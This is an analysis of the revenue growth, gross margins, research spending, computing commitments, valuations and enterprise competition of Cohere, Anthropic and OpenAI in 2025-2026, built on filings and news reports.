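Anthropic's figures below come from its filing, with the last quarter of 2025 calculated by subtraction. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure was about 2.6 times the revenue of a year earlier. OpenAI's figures for the two earlier quarters are calculated from that ratio and its audited total for 2025.

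| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth | Revenue added | OpenAI's revenue | Growth | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | | | about $3.8 billion | | |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion | about $4.9 billion | 28% | $1.1 billion |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 16% | $0.8 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | $6.7 billion | 18% | $1.0 billion |
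| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | $10.0 billion | nearly 50% | $3.3 billion |

OpenAI's quarterly revenue figures for 2025 are approximate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes revenue as almost three times that of a year earlier. If it was 2.9 times as high, OpenAI earned about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and its revenue grew by more than 50% in the fourth quarter.

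Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than the table shows. The growth rates are more comparable, because the booking method affects them only if the share of sales going through those platforms changes.

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply to 47% in the third quarter, but this added $5.4 billion to quarterly revenue, about eight times the $0.7 billion added by the 48% rise of late 2025. Without its price cuts, Anthropic would have grown about 52% in the third quarter, based on its own estimate of what they cost.

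OpenAI's growth sped up as Anthropic's slowed. In *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, 杨 (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, explained this by saying that revenue from business customers doubled in one quarter and now makes up half the total, while consumer revenue grew 20%. Those rates imply that business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and accounted for three-quarters of OpenAI's growth. The Straits Times attributes the growth to new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts. Because prices fell, customers' use of OpenAI's models probably grew even faster than revenue.

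OpenAI's growth should remain high for at least another quarter. Friar put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, while third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $40 billion, so September's revenue must have been well above the quarter's monthly average. Even without further growth from that level, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third.

### Growth during 2025

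Anthropic also grew much faster than Cohere in 2025. Anthropic said its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024, which implies about $197 million for the 2024 quarter. By the fourth quarter of 2025, revenue had grown about tenfold, or 79% a quarter.

OpenAI's growth rate was closer to Cohere's. Its recognised revenue rose 253%, from $3.70 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. During 2025, its quarterly revenue rose from about $1.9 billion in the first quarter to about $4.9 billion in the fourth. That is average growth of 37% a quarter, compared with about 40% for Cohere's ARR.

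Sacra reports faster growth for OpenAI than this, with annualised revenue rising from $4 billion at the end of 2024 to $13 billion in July 2025. The $4 billion is probably too low. OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2024 was $3.70 billion and it was growing quickly, so its annualised revenue by December must have been well above that. Sacra's figures for Anthropic, $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $5 billion in July 2025, agree better with the filing.

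Over the year to September 2026, Cohere's ARR rose by about 165%, OpenAI's quarterly revenue by about 160% and Anthropic's by 1,127%. Cohere grew at roughly the same rate as OpenAI, but from a base about a hundred times smaller.

### What a small base explains

A small company can reach high growth rates more easily because each sale is larger relative to its existing revenue. A contract worth $10 million a year would have raised Cohere's ARR by 16% at the end of 2024, by 4% at the end of 2025 and by about 2.5% in September 2026. The same contract would add about 0.015% to Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion. Cohere had only about 15 customers in autumn 2025 by its own count, so the timing of a few contracts could make a quarter impressive or poor.

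A larger company has to add more new business every quarter to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Cohere needed $31 million of new ARR to grow 50% from $62 million, but it would need $200 million to grow 50% from $400 million, which is more than it added in all of 2025. Some slowing as Cohere grows is therefore normal and not by itself a sign of trouble.

Base size can't explain why Anthropic grew faster than Cohere, though, because Anthropic's larger base should have slowed its percentage growth. Its annualised revenue rose by $21.6 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, adding the equivalent of Cohere's entire ARR about every two days. A general lack of business demand can't explain Cohere's slower growth either, since OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the same quarter.

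Comparing companies at the same size removes the base effect. Sacra puts OpenAI's ARR at $200 million at the end of 2022 and $2 billion at the end of 2023, a tenfold increase. Cohere, with ARR of $240 million at the end of 2025, is on course to roughly double in 2026. However, OpenAI had unusual advantages because it had just released ChatGPT, a consumer product with few serious competitors, whereas Cohere sells only to organisations that can choose among many capable models.

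Private deployment keeps computing costs out of Cohere's accounts, but it may also hold back the company's growth. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, so its sales rise as soon as existing customers send more requests, without a new contract. When demand jumps at a company that runs Cohere's models on its own servers, that company may have to buy and license more chips before Cohere earns anything extra.

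It also makes Cohere look smaller than a hosted competitor doing the same work, because Cohere's revenue excludes what the customer spends on chips. In the earlier example of a $10 million AI system, the private vendor received only half of what the customer spent. Doubling Cohere's ARR to allow for this would give about $800 million, still little more than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. The adjustment would not change Cohere's growth rate if customers kept spending the same proportion on chips.

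## Whether gross profit covers the cost of developing models

OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 did not even cover its sales and administrative costs, so outside funding paid for all of its research. Anthropic's revenue nearly covered all of its costs in the third quarter of 2026. Cohere reports a higher gross margin than OpenAI, but its gross profit is tiny compared with what it now plans to spend on models.

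### Cohere's gross profit beside OpenAI's

Cohere's gross profit for 2025 was probably about $84 million to $93 million, if its ARR grew at a steady rate, it booked revenue evenly over each contract, and the memo's 70% margin applies to the whole year's revenue.

A stricter definition of cost of revenue would not reduce gross profit much, since a 60% margin would still give $72 million to $80 million. The way Cohere books its licences could have a larger effect. If every contract was a one-year licence and Cohere booked the full fee on the day the licence began, 2025 revenue would have been about $240 million and gross profit $168 million.

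OpenAI made $5.57 billion of gross profit in the same year, at a margin of 43%. That is at least 60 times the main estimate for Cohere and 33 times the higher one. One percentage point of margin was worth $131 million to OpenAI, more than the main estimate of Cohere's gross profit.

Size matters so much because the cost of developing a model does not depend on how many customers use it. The revenue needed to pay for a model is its development cost divided by the gross margin. A company that spends $1 billion a year on development needs $1.4 billion of revenue at a 70% margin, $2.3 billion at 43% and $3.6 billion at 28%. OpenAI's gross profit passed $1 billion in 2024, when its margin was only 28%. Cohere's ARR was about $400 million in September 2026. At a 70% margin, that would produce about $280 million of gross profit a year, which would have to more than triple to reach $1 billion.

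### OpenAI's research spending

The audited results that Zitron obtained show where OpenAI's gross profit went. The percentages are shares of revenue.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $1.05 billion (28%) | $5.57 billion (43%) |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion (211%) | $19.18 billion (147%) |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion (30%) | $5.73 billion (44%) |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion (25%) | $1.57 billion (12%) |
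| Operating loss | $8.78 billion (237%) | $20.92 billion (160%) |

OpenAI's sales, marketing and administration cost $7.3 billion in 2025, so the company would have lost $1.7 billion even if it had done no research. Some of the sales and marketing expense is probably the cost of computing for free users of ChatGPT, but classifying that cost elsewhere would not change the operating loss.

OpenAI would still have made a loss with a gross margin like Cohere's. At 70%, it would have had $9.1 billion of gross profit and $1.8 billion left after sales and administration, which would have covered about a tenth of its research spending. Research spending was larger than revenue, so OpenAI would have made a loss even with a gross margin of 100%.

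More than half of the research spending, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes it mostly paid for training. OpenAI also reported a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, much larger than its operating loss. The difference comes mainly from a $41.55 billion accounting charge that OpenAI took when investors' convertible interests rose in value. Losses assigned to other owners partly offset the charge, which used no cash and has little bearing on whether OpenAI can afford its research.

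Research spending fell as a share of revenue between 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's margins have kept improving in 2026, but its losses have kept growing. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating margin improved to −109%, according to documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and cited in *OpenAI’s quarterly revenue reportedly hits $10bn as its losses grow* (Dina, 2026).

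Those figures imply that adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion in one quarter, from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue grew by $3.3 billion. The margin improved only because the loss grew by a smaller percentage than revenue. If OpenAI froze its costs at the third-quarter level, revenue would still have to double to cover them.

### Anthropic's operating result

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 3% of revenue. According to Rijo, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $693 million over the first half, which implies a first-quarter loss of about $1.67 billion. These results include all its training costs. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's costs exceeded its revenue by $1.3 billion.

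| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | +$2.46 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Companies choose which costs to leave out of an adjusted operating margin, so the two margins may not be on the same basis. Anthropic's adjusted result is $3.03 billion better than its operating loss. The $2.0 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations would explain two-thirds of the difference, and stock pay is the most likely explanation for most of the rest. Anthropic can't have left out all of its $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing, because that is more than the whole adjustment.

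OpenAI's definition does not appear to be public. If it excludes stock pay, as most companies' definitions do, OpenAI's loss under ordinary accounting was larger than $10.9 billion. Stock pay doesn't use cash, so excluding it makes sense when judging whether a company can fund its research from sales. It is still a cost to shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company.

No plausible difference in definitions would close a gap of 124 percentage points. Even with the donation charge and all stock pay included, Anthropic roughly broke even while OpenAI spent about twice what it earned. Both companies had gross margins of around 40% in 2025, so one could not infer this difference from gross margins alone.

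### Anthropic's computing commitments

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more on computing than it earns today. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports the following amounts from the amended filing:

| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| All purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion |
| Part that falls before the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion |
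| Part due in the 12 months after September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Part that Anthropic can end, or that depends on conditions not yet met | $213.8 billion |
| Further expected payments with no fixed amount, outside the total | $150 billion to $175 billion |

Nearly all of this is for computing and infrastructure. The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion, and 77% more than its annualized computing expense. To cover those payments while spending 58% of revenue on computing, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over those 12 months. Some payments will be for equipment whose cost Anthropic spreads over several years, so they should affect its reported profit less than its cash.

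Growth of that size is plausible for a company whose revenue rose 47% in its slowest recent quarter. But some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic has to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, so a slump in sales would turn a small operating loss into a very large one.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would pay for about 14 months of commitments at the first-year rate.

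### What is known about Cohere's costs

Cohere has not published its operating result or its research spending, but leaving aside any borrowing, it can't have lost more cash than its investors put in. 20VC's *Cohere Founder, Nick Frosst* (2025) puts that total at more than $900 million by September 2025. Cohere's cash losses over its first six years were therefore roughly $900 million at most. OpenAI spent about that much on research every two and a half weeks in 2025.

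Cohere has been frugal by that measure. It ended 2025 with $240 million of ARR and had raised a little under $4 for each dollar of ARR.

Cohere's selling costs may be rising, though. It told investors in October 2026 that it had 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, while its ARR had grown to about 2.65 times what it was. Average ARR per customer must have fallen by about 87%, from roughly $10 million to $1.3 million. Smaller customers usually cost more to win and support per dollar of revenue. Some of the new customers may have come with companies Cohere bought, and new customers often start small and expand later.

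### The Series E and the claim of capital efficiency

On 29 October 2026 Cohere announced the first close of a Series E, its fifth main round of private fundraising. Cohere aims to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, converts C$1.6 billion to US$1.14 billion. At that rate, the target is about US$5.0 billion and the valuation about US$25.4 billion. Amounts without a "C" are in US dollars.

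Cohere would not say how much investors had committed, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it", according to *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere's record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026). The German retail group Schwarz leads the round. It committed $600 million in April, when Cohere announced its deal with Aleph Alpha, in which Schwarz was a major shareholder (Fortune, 2026). Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government are new investors, while Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before.

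Canada will put in up to C$1.6 billion, almost a quarter of the target, for a stake of about 4.5% if Cohere raises the full amount. The government will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress against the promises listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) to additional computing infrastructure there. It must also stay headquartered and incorporated in Canada.

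These promises are expensive for a company of Cohere's size. The computing commitment alone is slightly larger than Canada's investment. If each new job costs C$200,000 a year, 1,000 jobs would cost about $143 million a year, half the gross profit that Cohere's ARR of about $400 million would produce.

At a gross profit of $280 million a year, Cohere would need almost 18 years to earn the $5 billion in this funding round, even if it spent nothing on sales or administration. Gomez wants Cohere to be profitable by 2029. If the $5 billion had to last until the end of that year, Cohere could spend about $1.6 billion a year more than it takes in, including its spending on infrastructure.

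Cohere's founders titled their blog post about the round *Who gets to build the frontier for AI*, and Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* says the funding will support Cohere's ambition to build frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world. Gomez made a political case for this in June, arguing that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers and build systems that they control from end to end (Fortune, 2026). His argument gives governments a reason to want a company like Cohere, but it doesn't show that Cohere can build such models cheaply or recover the cost from customers.

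Raising $5 billion only partly fits the "capital-efficient" model that Cohere had described to investors eight months earlier.

Cohere can fairly say that its claim was about delivery. Customers with private deployments will still buy their own chips if Cohere trains a better model. Cohere also avoids developing its own chips, one of its rivals' most expensive projects. *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won't get into the business of making chips* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Gomez ruled this out in September, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. $5 billion is modest by the field's standards. OpenAI spent that much on research in about three months of 2025 and lost more than twice as much in the third quarter of 2026.

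Cohere's promise to commit C$1.7 billion to computing by 2030 is harder to reconcile with the memo, because it holds whether or not customers' demand grows. Cohere said it avoided that kind of spending. With the full round, Cohere will have raised about $5.9 billion, or almost $15 for each dollar of its current ARR, compared with less than $4 at the end of 2025. ARR would have to reach about $1.6 billion for the ratio to return to its level at the end of 2025.

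The effect on gross margin depends on how Cohere uses the computing capacity. If Cohere uses it for training, the cost belongs under research, so gross margin stays the same while the operating loss grows. If Cohere uses it for Model Vault or other hosted services, the cost belongs under cost of revenue and would probably lower the margin. Cohere could therefore keep reporting a gross margin near 70% while becoming much more capital-intensive.

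### What investors pay for each dollar of revenue

Investors have valued Cohere more highly, relative to its sales, than its larger rivals. The table divides each valuation by ARR or run-rate revenue.

| Company and date | Valuation | ARR or run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, October 2026, before new money | $20.5 billion | about $400 million | 51 |
| Cohere, October 2026, with the full round | $25.4 billion | about $400 million | 64 |
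| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, 19 November 2026 | about $1.74 trillion | $67.8 billion | 26 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $22.8 billion | 37 |

The valuations of Anthropic in May and OpenAI in March come from Your AI Reference (2026), a small website. OpenAI's run rate for March is its first-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The lower valuation for Cohere, from Bloomberg, leaves out the new money. Anthropic's $965 billion includes the money it had just raised, so Cohere's multiple of 64 is the fairer comparison.

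Anthropic's November valuation comes from its first day of trading. It sold shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which values the company at about $1.74 trillion. The multiple of 26 is based on third-quarter revenue. It would be lower using November's revenue if sales had kept growing, and about 28 if revenue excluded the estimated share of sales that cloud platforms keep.

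OpenAI's multiple has changed the most since its last entry in the table. Its annualised revenue reached about $50 billion at the end of September, so its March valuation is now only 17 times revenue. A new valuation would probably be higher. At Anthropic's multiple of 26, OpenAI would be worth about $1.3 trillion.

Cohere's higher gross margin doesn't explain its higher valuation multiple. Including the full funding round, its valuation is about 91 times its annualised gross profit, or 73 times before the new money. Anthropic's valuation is about 61 times its annualised revenue minus all computing costs, including training. This comparison favours Cohere, because its gross profit is calculated before training costs. Recent growth doesn't explain the higher multiple either, since Cohere's ARR has grown by roughly 20% a quarter in 2026, while Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in its latest quarter.

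Investors may expect Cohere's growth to speed up once it has better models, and a small company has more room to multiply in size. Several also stand to gain in other ways. Canada wants a domestic supplier and new jobs, although it calls its stake a commercial investment. Nvidia sells the chips that Cohere will need, and Bell Canada is a customer. A price agreed with such investors is therefore weaker evidence of expected profits than a stock market price.

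## Competition for enterprise AI spending

Cohere is strongest with customers that have to run AI on computers they control. For other customers, it competes with more capable models from much larger companies, which cut their prices in 2026. Even customers that need control can now choose among good models that are free to download.

Competition can reduce Cohere's gross margin by pushing down its prices without lowering its delivery costs. If Cohere cut its prices by 20% and its costs stayed the same, its gross margin would fall from 70% to 62.5% and its gross profit would fall by 29%.

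### Business revenue at the three companies

OpenAI's revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to about $5 billion, half of its total revenue. For Anthropic, the nearest measure is revenue from customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, nearly all of which must be organisations. Sacra puts these customers' share of Anthropic's revenue at 74% in the 12 months to September. The table's figure for Anthropic is 74% of its third-quarter revenue, and the figure for Cohere is a quarter of its estimated ARR of $400 million.

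| Developer | Business revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $12.5 billion | 71% |
| OpenAI | about $5.0 billion | 28% |
| Cohere | about $0.1 billion | 0.6% |

The market also includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers, so each company's share of the whole market is smaller. Anthropic's figure is high relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud platforms, but the figure also leaves out businesses that spend less than $100,000. Correcting for either of these would not change Cohere's share much.

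Usage data is of little help in assessing Cohere. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ninth by tokens processed in the week ending 18 August. OpenRouter cautions that tokens don't translate directly into users or spending. Its ranking also can't include models running inside customers' own systems, where Cohere has done most of its business.

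### Anthropic's large customers

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the 12 months to September. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. The five largest provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue, or $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. In those nine months, each of the five paid Anthropic an average of four times Cohere's ARR. The other large customers averaged about $1.5 million over the 12 months, close to Cohere's current average.

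The cloud platforms don't seem to be among the five. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together bring in more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue, so at least one of them must bring in over 13%, yet Anthropic reports that no customer accounts for more than 10%. Anthropic probably counts the companies that buy through the platforms as its own customers.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. Its total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times its level a year earlier. If both figures cover the same periods, those customers now provide almost three-quarters of revenue. Cohere's retention can't be much above 265%, because its total ARR, including new customers, grew to only about 2.65 times its earlier level.

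Anthropic's customers could also leave quickly. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, about a fifth of its annualised revenue. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, whose software reviews legal contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Several of Cohere's large customers have signed multi-year contracts, which should protect its prices until renewal.

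### Cohere's 300 customers

Cohere says its number of customers rose from about 15 to 300 in the year to October 2026, which lowered average ARR per customer from about $10 million to $1.3 million.

The earlier average looks too high. At the list price on Amazon's marketplace, running one copy of Command A all year costs a customer about $300,000 in software fees, so $10 million would pay for about 33 copies for a year. Cohere may have counted only its largest accounts as customers while including payments from all accounts in ARR.

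Datamation's *Canadian AI Startup Cohere Hits $7B Valuation*, from September 2025, lists Oracle, Dell, Bell, Fujitsu, SAP, the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) and the Healthcare of Ontario Pension Plan as Cohere customers. Sacra adds LG and Notion. Those nine would be more than half of Cohere's customers at the time, although Cohere also let developers sign up online and pay by the token.

Some of the nine are partners as well as customers. Dell offers North to companies that want it on their own servers, and SAP builds Cohere's models into its business software. Cohere could count Dell as one customer or count every company that buys North through Dell. Switching from the first method to the second would raise the total without any new sales. There is no evidence that Cohere did this, but it has not published its definition of a customer.

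Acquisitions probably explain little of the increase. On 13 November, two weeks after giving the customer count, Cohere announced that it had completed its purchase of AISLE, a cybersecurity company, and that the team behind cubic, a code-review company, had joined. The count could include Aleph Alpha if that deal closed in October. The ARR growth figure is unlikely to include it, because the figure runs only to the end of September and the deal still needed regulatory approval in the middle of that month.

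The more Cohere's new customers pay, the less it depends on its original ones. The table is based on the assumptions that ARR rose from $150 million to $398 million and that all 15 original customers stayed.

| Average ARR per new customer | ARR from 285 new customers | ARR from the original 15 | Original customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $29 million | $369 million | 93% |
| $250,000 | $71 million | $327 million | 82% |
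| $500,000 | $143 million | $255 million | 64% |
| $870,000 | $248 million | $150 million | 38% |

In the last row of the table, all the growth comes from new customers, and the original 15 still provide 38% of ARR. If most new customers started with small projects, a few accounts could provide most of Cohere's ARR, and each would have strong leverage when negotiating a renewal. However, if the count of 15 excluded smaller accounts, the table overstates Cohere's dependence on a few accounts.

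Some of Cohere's customers are also its investors. The Ontario pension plan had invested in Cohere before the 2025 round, and Bell's venture arm joined the latest one. Their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than purchases by companies with no stake in Cohere.

### Demand for control over AI

Banks, governments and defence companies often have to keep sensitive records on systems they control. Cohere argues that these organisations increasingly need AI that runs in private clouds, on their own premises or on "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside world. It also argues that they shouldn't have to give up the best AI to get that control.

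Governments also worry about depending on a foreign supplier that could withdraw its service. Dina reports that when Canada announced its investment in October, Prime Minister Mark Carney complained that a few companies in a few countries hold the most powerful AI systems. A supplier that hosts its own models can also cut off a customer for its own reasons. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and enforcing those rules could end some of those sales. A bank that follows the rules faces little risk of this, but a defence ministry may not want a foreign company to decide what counts as acceptable use.

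Cohere's named customers fit this argument. Its October list includes Bell Canada, Fujitsu, RBC, TD Bank, the accounting firm PwC and the German submarine and warship builder TKMS. None appears to have published what it pays Cohere. Canada's 2025 agreement to expand the use of Cohere's technology in public services was non-binding, according to the stock-research site GuruFocus. Anthropic's multi-year partnership with the data company Snowflake has a published value of $200 million, half of Cohere's ARR.

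Cohere's customers can also buy from its rivals. PwC, for example, is also deploying Claude internally and building it into work for clients. It may use Cohere for its most sensitive material and Claude for the rest, which would give Cohere only part of the budget even at a company that values control.

### Aleph Alpha and the Schwarz Group

Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha is its main attempt to win European customers of this kind. The two companies announced the plan in April 2026 and signed the final agreement on 16 September. Cohere said the combined company would have more than 1,000 staff and keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, was to become Cohere's chief operating officer when the deal closed. On 13 November Cohere listed the merger among four transactions it had completed during the year, though it doesn't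 appear to have announced the closing separately.

The $20 billion value reported in Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026) almost certainly covers the combined company. Aleph Alpha had revenue of less than €1 million in 2023, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). That is very little for a German AI developer offering the national control that European politicians were asking for. Its sales may have grown since it moved towards applications, but the 2023 figure suggests that political support does not necessarily lead to spending. Aleph Alpha still develops some models, and in early October it released one called Kolibri for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

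The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is Cohere's lead investor and will supply it with computing through its cloud business, STACKIT. Schwarz is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. Cohere can therefore offer a German ministry a system that no American developer or cloud company runs, although the chips will probably be American. If Cohere rents the computing from STACKIT and resells it, those sales will earn a lower gross margin than its licences.

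Mistral competes with Cohere for the same customers and has an advantage in France, where it is the domestic supplier. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. A European government that wants to avoid American suppliers can therefore make Cohere compete with Mistral on price.

### Stronger models on familiar clouds

Many regulated companies already keep their data with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All three sell Claude, so a bank can add it under an existing contract with a provider it has already vetted. The bank doesn't get its own copy of the model and can't run it on an isolated network. These limits may not matter to a bank that only wants its data kept within a cloud it trusts. If they don't, Cohere loses much of its advantage.

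Cohere's models are also weaker than its competitors'. Command A+ scores well below open models of similar size on Artificial Analysis's index, and customers could run those models privately too. It is even further behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cohere has responded partly by selling more than a model. It presents North 2 as a combination of security, cost control and AI agents that "runs wherever your data lives". For a task such as finding a clause in a company's own contracts, good access to the documents may matter more than the model's general ability. Long tasks are harder for a weak model, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. Cohere plans to spend much of its new funding on better models, which suggests that it doesn't expect North alone to make up for a weaker model.

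### Price cuts in 2026

Price cuts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue in the third quarter, and OpenAI cut its prices too. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic markets for faster, cheaper work, now costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Cohere's list prices for Command A are $2.50 and $10 for the same amounts.

Most of Cohere's customers have private deployments and don't pay by the token, but cheaper hosted models still put pressure on its prices. For a customer running Command A on two rented H100s, Cohere's software costs $34.25 an hour at list price and the chips perhaps $6, for a total of about $40. Sonnet 5.5 costs an average of $4 per million tokens if three-quarters are input and one-quarter output. The private deployment is therefore cheaper only if the customer processes more than 10 million tokens an hour, or about 2,800 a second, day and night.

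Few companies have demand that steady. If Anthropic halved its price again, the break-even point would double to 20 million tokens an hour, and two GPUs might not be able to process that many. Cohere's software fee makes up 85% of the private customer's cost, so the customer would try to negotiate it down. Cohere's large customers probably already pay less than the list price, as do many of Anthropic's.

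Cohere responds that its customers can predict their bills. Agents use so many tokens that a company paying by the token can spend more even as prices fall, while a company paying by the GPU knows its cost in advance. That helps a finance department, though a spending cap on a hosted service offers some of the same protection. The comparison hardly matters to a customer that can't legally send its data to a hosted service.

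### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. It gives customers the same control over their data as a private deployment from Cohere, often without a licence fee. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Customers who don't want to run it themselves can use Fireworks, an American company that offers it on servers in the United States and keeps none of their data.

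Cohere's Command A+ has a clear advantage over Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the hardware it requires. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so a customer would need at least 18 H100s to hold the model, compared with two for Command A+. A bank with one small server can run Command A+ but not Kimi K3. However, the bank could also choose one of the stronger open models of Command A+'s size.

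Some governments and defence companies will refuse to use a Chinese model even on their own servers, because they can't fully check how its developer trained it. Cohere's Canadian origin helps with those buyers, as Mistral's French origin does.

Cohere has mostly sided with the open-weight developers. In July 2026 it signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in support of open-weight models. Nichols (2026) notes in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that Anthropic was the exception among the biggest developers. Besides Command A+, Cohere has released an open coding model with 30 billion parameters, described in its *North Mini Code*.

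If the model is free, Cohere has to charge for other things, mainly North, support and the work of connecting agents to a customer's records. Customers can replace a model fairly easily, but a customer with hundreds of agents on North would have to rebuild and retest them elsewhere, which gives Cohere some power over prices when contracts come up for renewal. However, connecting agents to customers' records takes many engineers, so Cohere could keep its customers and still lose part of its margin, as Zhipu did on its agent systems.
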